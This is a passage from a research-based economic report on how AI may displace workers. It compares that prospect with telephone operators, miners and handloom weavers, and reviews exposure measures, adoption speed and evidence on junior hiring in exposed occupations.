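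The table gives the effect of dial service ten years later, in percentage points.

| Age as an operator | Still a telephone operator | Working at all | In a lower-paying occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −2.8 | +6.2 |
| 21–25 | −8.3 | −3.2 | +18.6 |
| 26 and over | −12.0 | −7.5 | +6.1 |
| All ages | −8.1 | −3.6 | +10.1 |

The estimates for each age group are imprecise. Chance could explain the fall in employment among women under 26 and the older women's moves to lower-paying occupations, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the fall in employment among the older women.

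These effects look small beside the miners' losses, but they are averages over all operators, most of whom would have left the switchboard within ten years anyway. For every 100 operators over 25, dial service left 12 fewer working as operators a decade later and 7.5 fewer working at all. If the drop in employment came entirely from the lost operator jobs, about six in ten of the older women who lost a job they would have kept had no work a decade later. A simpler version of the comparison gives just under half. Either share is high for people with good skills in towns where office work was growing, although married women in the 1930s had more reasons than miners to stop looking for work.

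Operators who were still working held jobs in occupations that typically paid 5 to 6 percent less than those they would have held without dial service. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so this figure does not include drops in pay within an occupation.

For a 1933 report, the US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after the change, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. The other 27 had apparently found no work. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

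The number of operators in the telephone industry at first grew nationally, from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because many cities still had manual exchanges and the network was growing. Hotels, hospitals and other firms were also hiring operators for their own switchboards. Yet few displaced operators moved to these jobs. Older operators did badly even though their work, unlike the miners', still existed elsewhere.

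### The young women who came later

Among later cohorts of young women, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points after a city got dial service, but the overall employment rate changed by only 0.03 points. The margin of error is wide enough that overall employment could have fallen by as much as operator employment did, though this is unlikely.

For every 100 young women with jobs, there were 1.5 fewer operators, 0.8 more restaurant workers and 0.5 more typists and secretaries. Women in their early twenties were more likely to go into offices, and teenagers into restaurants. The average pay of the occupations young women worked in fell by about 1 percent.

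Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for women who would otherwise have worked for the telephone company. A doctor, for instance, could now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Cheaper telephone calls did not create these jobs, since telephone companies usually raised their charges when they installed dials.

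The operators' experience may be too favourable a guide to AI, because offices were hiring women throughout the period. About 20 percent of American women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50 percent did by 1950. Operators also made up only about 2 percent of women's employment. Office clerks alone made up a similar share of all American jobs in 2017, according to an earlier version of Feigenbaum and Gross's study, and AI affects many other occupations.

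AT&T also automated switching slowly across the country. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) attributes this partly to how closely switching was tied to billing, pricing and equipment, which all had to change with it. The last exchange was automated in 1978, so job losses that were sudden in each town were spread out over time nationally.

### White-collar workers since the late 1970s

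Recent AI has not existed long enough for anyone to follow the people it displaced for a decade. The nearest substitute is a study of earlier technologies, *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023), which linked the wording of breakthrough patents to descriptions of each occupation's tasks. It classed a technology as labour-saving if the technology resembled an occupation's routine tasks and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the others. The study then followed individual Americans' earnings from 1978 to 2016, even when people changed employer or occupation.

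Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of the workers it affected, whether they did manual or office work and whether or not they had a degree. Age also made little difference. More than half of the average loss arose because more people took a large pay cut when they changed employer. These findings are good evidence that a degree did not protect office workers whose tasks were automated, even in decades when other office work was plentiful.

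Technology that helped workers raised employment in the affected jobs and the earnings of new entrants, but people already in those jobs earned slightly less. The losses were concentrated among older, better-paid and white-collar workers, probably because their expertise had gone out of date. The technology benefited other workers in the same industries whose own tasks it did not affect.

Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, suggests that AI might raise demand for an occupation by freeing its members to do other tasks, while the people already in it lack the skills for those tasks. Firms would then hire younger people and let the existing staff go, even as the occupation grew.

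### Which exposed workers could adapt

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure how well American workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. Their index combines four things:

- typical savings, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses;
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, especially growing ones;
- how dense the local labour markets are where its members work;
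- the share of its members aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They weighted the four equally and ranked 356 occupations, which cover 96 percent of the workforce. A score of 14 means the average person in the occupation is better placed than 14 percent of American workers.

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that occupations more exposed to AI tend to score higher on capacity to adapt to job loss. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt, and about 86 percent of them are women.

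| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed to AI | Capacity to adapt (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |

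The three clerical occupations in the table account for more than four-fifths of the 6.1 million. Some well-paid workers score lower than their savings would suggest. Accountants and programmers, for example, rank only in the middle of the highly exposed occupations because their skills are specialised or many of them are older.

The most vulnerable workers are more spread out than miners were. They make up 2.4 to 6.9 percent of the workforce in American towns and cities, while miners made up more than a third in the most coal-dependent counties. The shares are highest in state capitals and college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming. Even if every vulnerable clerk in Laramie lost their job, most of the town's shops would keep most of their customers. This dispersion is the best reason to expect less damage to towns and children than in the coalfields.

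The index is a reasonable way to decide whom to worry about first, but a poor guide to how much anyone would lose. It ranks workers against one another, so half of them score above average even if all of them would cope badly. Nobody has yet tested the scores against what happened to people displaced by AI. Papanikolaou adds that the index leaves out home equity, the main form of saving for many families, and that its four parts should be weighted by how much each reduces losses. Workers in the same occupation also differ, but the index gives a 30-year-old software developer in San Francisco the same score as a 56-year-old one in a small town.

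### When similar jobs shrink together

The largest uncertainty is whether the jobs displaced office workers would move to will still exist. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from local layoffs, and that if AI affects related occupations at the same time, the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' personal advantages.

Their measure of transferable skills cannot capture this. It averages an occupation's similarity to all the others, giving more weight to those that government statisticians expect to employ more people in 2034. Suppose an analyst could move into either of two fields with two million jobs each, and the analyst's skills are a 90 percent match for one and 30 percent for the other. The average is 60 percent. If AI eliminated half the jobs in both fields, the average would still be 60 percent, although there would be two million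 fewer jobs. If AI halved just the better-matched field, the average would fall only to 50 percent.

Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, in *Labor, Despite AI*, are more optimistic. In their model, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 percent even if the cost of adopting AI falls by 90 percent and exposure to it rises ninefold, largely because workers retrain. But the model relies on an estimate that AI and workers strongly complement each other, which might not hold for much more capable systems. A low unemployment rate also doesn't show how much people earn after retraining.

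For a professional who loses a job while similar work is still available, an ordinary layoff is a better guide than a pit closure. That professional seems more likely to lose one to three years of pay than the four to six that miners lost. A secretary in her late fifties with few savings is in a weaker position. Her closest precedent is probably the older telephone operators, many of whom did not work again even though their towns did well.

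If accountants, paralegals, programmers and administrators all lost work within a few years, having a degree and living in a big city would help them much less, because the people competing for each vacancy would have the same advantages. Their training would count for little in most of the remaining jobs. Well-paid professionals could therefore lose more pay than the miners did, though most would start with more savings.

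## How broad and how fast AI displacement could be

Whether accountants, programmers and administrators lose work at the same time depends on how much of their work AI can do and how quickly employers hand it over. We can compare the breadth and speed of this displacement with those of the industrial revolution and the collapse of coal mining.

### Shares of the workforce

The United States now has about 25 times as many workers as Britain had in 1820, so the table shows each group as a share of all workers in its country.

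| Group | Share of all workers |
|---|---|
| Hand spinners, Britain, about 1770 | 18%, many of them part-time |
| Handloom weavers, Britain, 1820 | 4% |
| Farmers and farm labourers, United States, 1900 | 40% |
| Telephone operators, United States, 1920 | 0.4% |
| Coal miners, Britain, 1920 | over 5% |
| Coal miners, Britain, 1980 | 1% |
| Office and administrative support, United States, 2026 | 10% |
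| All knowledge workers, United States, 2026 | under 55% |

Several of these shares depend on rough estimates of the workforce. Great Britain had about 14 million people in 1821, so if 44 percent of them worked, it had 6.2 million workers. The figure for spinners is based on the same assumption that 44 percent of people worked. It exaggerates their importance, because a typical spinner may have worked only 40 percent of full time, which would lower their share of the country's work to about 7 percent. Operators made up about 2 percent of working women in the United States, and women were about a fifth of the workforce. Saville's coal figure is for 1920, the industry's peak. By 1980 coal employed roughly 240,000 of Britain's 25 million workers.

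Knowledge work is the only group in the table with a larger share of workers than American farming once had. Deming, Ong and Summers report in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024) that farming now employs less than 2 percent of workers. These shares show how many people a change could affect, not how many it would displace. Manning and Aguirre identified 6.1 million Americans as both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, which is about 4 percent of the workforce, the same share as the weavers in 1820.

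### How researchers measure exposure

Most estimates of how much work AI could affect are based on *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). They used O\*NET, a US government database that lists more than 19,000 tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Human raters and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. A job with ten equally important tasks, two scoring 1 and four scoring 0.5, has an exposure of 40 percent.

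By this measure, 80 percent of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks were exposed, and 19 percent in occupations where at least half were. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt the technology or separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. They also warned that their raters knew a lot about AI but little about many of the occupations.

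The half-point for tasks that need extra software matters more than it seems to. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven newer AI models rescore the tasks, assuming a current system that can browse the web and use office programs. They then counted the Americans in occupations with exposure above one half, varying the credit for tasks that need extra software.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 scores | 2026 scores |
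|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

On the 2023 scores, this choice changes the share of employees counted from 4 percent to 57 percent. No data can settle the choice, because it depends on how much weight to give software that nobody has built yet. The 2026 scores also tend to be low, because Mouchel and colleagues adjusted them to fit records of how people use Claude, and most tasks never appear in those records. Without that adjustment, the middle figure is 39 million. The new scores also change the ranking of occupations. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21.

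In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which is based on how people actually use AI. It counts a task only if the 2023 scores rate it as feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. Uses that assist a person count half as much as uses that automate a task. The 2023 scores rated 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs as feasible for AI, but observed exposure in those jobs was 33 percent. Observed exposure was 75 percent for computer programmers and zero for 30 percent of all workers, including cooks and bartenders.

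*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that scores based on Claude usage are partly built from the theoretical scores, so they are not independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. They also don't count a lawyer who uses a specialised legal AI program instead of Claude.

Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular users of Claude, who said AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests but less than the theoretical scores suggest. Over a third expected it to be able to do most of their tasks within a year. The general workforce would probably give lower figures, because the people surveyed already use AI a lot and about 30 percent of them work in computing.

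*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether a model could master them through reinforcement learning, which means practising with automatic feedback on the results. Data entry, proofreading and payroll work score highest because a computer can easily check the output. About 44 percent of tasks score zero because they require a body. This measure is probably a better guide to the next few years than records of present use, but it does not show whether an employer would want to automate the task.

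### Why exposure is a poor forecast of job loss

The share of jobs lost to AI can be smaller than the share of work exposed to it. Suppose a hundred clerks spend half their time on tasks that AI makes twice as fast, which is an exposure of 50 percent. Each clerk saves a quarter of the week, so the same work needs 75 clerks. Fewer lose their jobs if cheaper service brings in more customers. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that firms will hand work to AI when it costs less than a person, not as soon as it can do the job.

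Exposure measures can also understate the harm. The 2023 scores assumed much weaker systems than today's. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) warns that records of AI use lag behind what AI can do wherever firms adopt it slowly. Exposure measures also leave out competition from other firms. A bookkeeper whose employer never buys AI could still lose clients to a firm that does, as American shoemakers lost customers to distant factories.

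Both kinds of measure match official forecasts weakly at best. Anthropic found that for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, US government statisticians expect an occupation's growth to 2034 to be 0.6 points lower. The 2023 scores alone showed no such relationship.

### Occupational change since 1880

To judge how unusual a large shift in jobs would be, Deming and colleagues measured how much the mix of American occupations changed in each decade. They sorted jobs into 20 groups and added up the changes in each group's share of employment, counting both rises and falls as positive. They call the total churn. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which together added 3.1 points to churn.

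The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest for the job market since 1880, even though computers and the internet were spreading through offices. The most turbulent were 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railways.

The calm may have ended, because churn was higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, and slightly higher when measured to 2024. But those years include the pandemic, and a span of twelve or fourteen years allows more change than the single decades it is compared with. Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while jobs for people who stock shelves and fill orders rose by about a million. Language models cannot explain much of this, because they had barely reached workplaces by then.

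Churn measures how much the mix of jobs changed, but not who was harmed. If older farmers retire and their children take factory jobs, churn is high even though nobody has been laid off. Churn can also stay low while a small group loses its livelihood, as British miners did. The long period of low churn is therefore good evidence that computers changed the mix of jobs gradually, but weaker evidence that they did little harm.

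### How fast an occupation can shrink without layoffs

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if it shrinks slowly enough. Suppose people work for forty years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age. Then one in forty, or 2.5 percent, retires each year. If employers cut jobs more slowly than that, they can do it by hiring fewer young people.

| Occupation | Period | Average fall in jobs per year |
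|---|---|---|
| American farming | 1900–1970 | about 2% |
| American secretaries, typists and similar staff | 1990–2024 | about 2% |
| British handloom weaving | 1831–1847 | 9% |
| British coal mining | 1980–1994 | 15% |

The two American figures are approximate because they combine the shares that Deming and colleagues report with rough estimates of total employment. Secretaries and similar staff held 5.8 percent of American jobs in 1990 and 2.2 percent in 2024. Retirements could in principle have absorbed even this large decline, but not the losses in weaving or coal.

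AI could follow either pattern. If it eliminated half of all office and administrative support jobs over twenty years, the number of jobs would fall by 3.4 percent a year, only a little faster than people retire. Over five years, the number would fall by 13 percent a year, almost as fast as employment fell in British coal mining. Many office workers also change jobs long before they retire, so firms could cut jobs faster without layoffs, but only if those who leave can find work elsewhere. The same job losses could therefore displace millions of current workers or mainly keep young people from entering the occupation, depending on how fast they happen.

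### How quickly AI is spreading

The power loom spread quickly once it became profitable. From 1813 to 1833, the number in Britain doubled about every three years and nine months. But making it profitable had taken about twenty years, and every new loom needed space in a mill and power from an engine or waterwheel.

Electricity took decades to spread. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but twenty years later only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and in the early 1920s half of factory capacity still lacked electric power. Factory owners got the full benefit only after they rearranged their buildings, which no longer had to be laid out around a central driveshaft. Deming and colleagues expect AI to take decades as well, because firms will have to reorganise around it.

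People have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, according to Chicago Booth Review. An office can start using it in a day, without a new building. But use at work is well below what the industry claims, according to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that Potts (2026) reports in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. Both findings can be true because someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email counts as a user even if their job has hardly changed.

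AI's abilities are also growing faster than firms can reorganise. In mid-2025 most people used Claude by chatting with it. A year later many sessions were long tasks that it did largely alone, sometimes for hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 such AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff could not keep up with what the agents produced. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read all of their agents' output.

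Anthropic makes the technology and has rebuilt its work around it, so other firms will probably take years to get that far. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports, from interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, that the most valuable uses often required reorganising roles and workplaces. This need to reorganise is the main reason to expect a slower change than AI's abilities alone would allow. It is less reassuring than it was for electricity, because AI, unlike earlier machines, can help with the reorganising. Eloundou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models might help to build the software that makes them useful, and so speed up their own adoption.

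### Whether physical and care work would stay open

Someone who loses an office job might become a care worker, an electrician or a driver, but how long those jobs stay open depends partly on robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings such as a tidy warehouse. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to robots, whereas nursing and general repair are not. Together, robots and language models can do tasks that take up about 80 percent of all working time. Most of the remaining work depends heavily on dealing with people or on physical skills that robots lack.

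Physical work is far better protected than this suggests, because robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of all tasks. According to the Korean article *Robots Can Do 74% of Physical Work* (Choi, 2026), a robot can weld, for example, but one that also moved large parts, climbed ladders and checked the quality of the work would cost about five times as much as a human welder. Robot prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, robots would take about forty years to become cheaper than people for 10 percent of tasks.

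That forecast depends heavily on the rate. At 3 percent a year, prices would take forty years to fall by 70 percent. At 15 percent a year, they would take about seven and a half. Robots could also become cheaper per task by working faster or needing less supervision. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) notes that their ability to handle objects may improve substantially in a short time. In a test that Anthropic described in June 2026, its models still struggled to make a robot move a beach ball precisely. By September, Isola (2026) was arguing in *Robot-Use Agents* that the obstacles to letting language models control robots directly were starting to disappear. Physical work is therefore likely to remain open to people for the next several years, but a thirty-year-old worker cannot count on it for a whole career.

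Care work looks safer than driving, though AI can help with part of it. In the 2023 scores, exposure was 59.9 percent for healthcare practitioners and 50.5 percent for social services, according to Euronews (2026). Much of this is presumably record-keeping. Paediatricians, for instance, fall from 0.48 to 0.05 in the scores by Mouchel and colleagues, which base a task's exposure on its most time-consuming part.

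An open job may not be a good replacement for a lost one. Most low-paid service work stopped adding jobs after 2010, with health support the main exception. Deming and colleagues attribute this mostly to rising wages and a shortage of workers, so employers may have room for displaced office staff. But a secretary who becomes a home health aide may take a large pay cut, and becoming a nurse or an electrician takes years of training. Between 2016 and 2022, the shares of American employment in low-paid and middle-paid jobs each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share in high-paid jobs rose by slightly more than 4. The growing occupations were mostly professional and technical, and AI can now do much of that work.

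### Adding up the losses

A smaller loss per person can do more total harm if it affects many more people. The British pit closures displaced about 200,000 miners, who each lost roughly five years of pay. Spread across Britain's 25 million workers, that loss comes to about two weeks of pay per worker. If AI displaced 5 percent of workers and each lost 1.7 years of pay, as after an ordinary mass layoff, the loss would be more than four weeks of pay per worker. In the United States, 5 percent of workers is about half the number who work in office and administrative support.

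| Case | Share displaced | Years of pay lost by each | Loss spread over all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British miners | 0.8% | 5 | 0.04 years |
| AI, ordinary layoffs | 5% | 1.7 | 0.085 years |
| AI, layoffs during high unemployment | 5% | 2.8 | 0.14 years |
| AI, losses as large as the miners' | 5% | 5 | 0.25 years |

The 5 percent figure is an illustration, not a forecast. At 1.7 years per displaced worker, AI would match the miners' total if it displaced 2.4 percent of workers, or about 4 million Americans. The calculation also assumes that AI displaces each person only once.

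The estimate for miners covers the fifteen years after they lost their jobs and the estimate for ordinary layoffs covers twenty, so the comparison slightly favours the pit closures. The closures took fourteen years. If AI displaced 5 percent of workers over twenty years, each year would add about 1.5 times as much loss as a year of the closures did. If it displaced them over five years, each year would add about six times as much, and higher unemployment would make each person's loss worse on top of that.

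The sum counts only the people displaced. If one other local job disappeared for each mining job lost, as Nason and colleagues estimate for Appalachia, and the workers in those jobs lost as much as the miners did, the British total would double to 0.08 years and nearly match the first AI case. The AI totals would probably grow by less, because office workers are more spread out than miners were.

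Adding up lost years of pay also treats five people who each lose one year as equivalent to one person who loses five. Most families can get through a one-year loss by spending savings or putting off a move, but they can lose their home after a five-year loss. Workers could therefore lose twice as much pay in total as the miners did and suffer less misery, as long as they found new jobs quickly and governments helped those who did not.

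## What has happened to AI-exposed workers so far

By late 2026, AI had not displaced anything like 5 percent of American workers, which would be about 8 million people. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei thinks AI could cause by about 2030.

AI may have harmed workers even if unemployment is low. Total employment also held up when handloom weavers' pay collapsed and when many older telephone operators stopped working. The signs of harm to look for are lower pay in exposed jobs, fewer openings for young people, and displaced workers who struggle to find new work.

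### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Journalists most often quote Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs that companies attribute to AI, which reached 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, as Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The British pit closures displaced about as many people, but the workforce in the AI count is more than six times as large. From 2023 to 2025, 7.4 million Americans lost their jobs for all reasons, according to a government survey cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). That is about 206,000 a month, roughly the number of layoffs attributed to AI in three and a half years.

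The true number could be higher or lower. Goldman counts a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason, which leaves out vacancies that firms never fill and teams that shrink as people leave. But a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of AI. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm keeps a separate count, said in April 2026 that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

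Challenger's monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI depend heavily on what companies choose to announce. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total. In October they blamed it for only 1,265, a 97 percent drop too large to reflect a change in what AI can do.

Goldman's economists also estimated, as of June, that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, which over a year would be less than 0.1 percent of American employment. They estimate that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 above trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can take them.

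### Labour's falling share of income

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This is consistent with the fear that AI enriches owners at workers' expense, but it is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

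The labour share began falling long before generative AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) cites a different government measure of it, which fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The causes of the decline in the 2000s may still be lowering the labour share now.

Labour's share of income can also fall without anyone losing pay. Suppose workers receive $50 of every $100 of income, and then chip makers and data-centre builders earn an extra $1 of profit. Workers still receive $50, but their share drops to 49.5 percent. AI would have caused that fall through an investment boom, without displacing any workers. Conversely, on Crafts's figures, labour's share of British income rose between 1800 and 1820, while the weavers were being ruined.

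### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Comparing exposed workers with other workers is a better test. In July 2026, Lichtenberg recounts, McCrory used government survey data to compare people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates with people in less exposed jobs. He found that the exposed workers had not become more likely to be unemployed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, but independent researchers have found much the same.

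Yale's Budget Lab tracked the mix of occupations in the American workforce for 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of Americans working in the jobs most at risk should have shrunk. The lab reported in an article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that the labour market was broadly stable. The study period ended in the summer of 2025, before firms made much use of AI agents that work alone for hours.

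Neither method would reliably detect trouble among new graduates. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never been hired as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. Young workers are also too small a group to change the national mix of occupations much.

California has more detailed records, because people who claim unemployment benefits there choose their old occupation from a list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matched those occupations to exposure scores. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims from 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8 percent from 2017 to 2019, but the paper found no statistically significant rise through May 2026. The three-month average number of claims from these occupations fell slightly in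 October, to about 49,800, according to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026).

Some groups did worse. Unemployment claims rose after ChatGPT's release among graduates from highly exposed occupations, and among highly exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. In May 2026 many of these groups were still filing more claims than before the pandemic. Technology firms overhired during the pandemic, which could explain a rise in 2023 but less convincingly explains one that lasted into 2026.

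Goldman's economists describe a similar pattern nationally. In August they wrote that AI's effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October they saw these effects spreading beyond technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

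The clearest sign of harm is in the hiring of young people. The unemployment rate among new American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups using the 2023 exposure scores, then counted the workers of each age in each group.

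Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. The exposed groups therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent.

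Older workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. The youngest workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent overall.

The shortfall comes from less hiring rather than more dismissals. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and departures fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Something similar happened in English bootmaking. Reduced hiring harms existing workers much less than a pit closure does, but it may leave graduates without jobs that use their training.

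Growth in less exposed jobs made up for about two-thirds of the jobs young people lost in exposed ones. Exposed jobs accounted for 57 percent of young people's employment in 2022, so their decline alone would have cut the group's total employment by about 6 percent. Young women in the 1920s did slightly better when telephone exchanges switched to dial, since their overall employment hardly changed.

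*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found a weaker sign of the same pattern in a national survey. It estimates that hiring of young people into exposed occupations has slowed by 14 percent since 2022, but the result is barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or chosen other careers.

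### Whether AI caused the shortfall

Economists have proposed other causes for the drop in junior hiring, including higher interest rates, earlier overhiring, offshoring and disrupted education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested most of them by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25 in firms that ADP has served since 2018.

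| Adjustment | Employment growth in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates lead firms to hire less, which hurts people looking for a first job most. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates tend to be ones like construction, where AI can do little, and adjusting for this sensitivity doesn't change the gap. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how jobs responded to rates before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the cause, since the gap kept widening after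 rates stopped rising and began to fall.

Overhiring explains part of the decline in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, but mainly the part before 2023. During the pandemic, their employment in these occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and that gain had disappeared by November 2022. If firms had only been reversing their pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points. The decline is almost the same when computer occupations are left out and only slightly smaller when technology firms are left out, so a slump confined to the technology industry can't explain it.

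Offshoring is harder to test. Firms may be able to hire abroad for jobs that people can do from home, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the gap exists only in those jobs. The gap also appears in jobs such as bank teller and receptionist, which firms can't easily send abroad. Remote work therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the test doesn't measure how many jobs firms moved abroad, so offshoring could still explain some of the gap.

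Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll records and still found a link with AI. The results therefore seem to differ because of the data, and neither source covers the whole workforce.

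The most serious problem for the view that AI is to blame is that adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap. With all three adjustments, chance could plausibly explain what remains. Part of the gap may exist because the pandemic disrupted students' schooling and left them less prepared for graduate jobs. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for graduate share may also remove part of AI's effect. Exposed jobs that few graduates do, such as clerical work, have also declined, and poor preparation at university cannot explain that.

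Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, but did not follow the same pattern where people mostly use it for help with their own work. The link between automation and falling employment weakens steadily with workers' age. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously explain these differences.

The size of the national shortfall is uncertain, partly because the ADP clients in the sample are mostly larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll records but 2 points in the Census Bureau's main household survey, where it is small enough to be chance. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, so the payroll result is most reliable for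 the office industries where economists would expect AI to matter first.

### Danish firms with and without AI

ADP hides the identity of its clients, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot check whether the firms that stopped hiring juniors were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) can check this in Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about AI chatbots in late 2024 and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks.

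They then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 chatbots had no detectable effect on average earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

Employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. If AI had been replacing junior staff directly, their employment should have fallen faster where firms adopted it. This is the best evidence that something else caused the early part of the decline.

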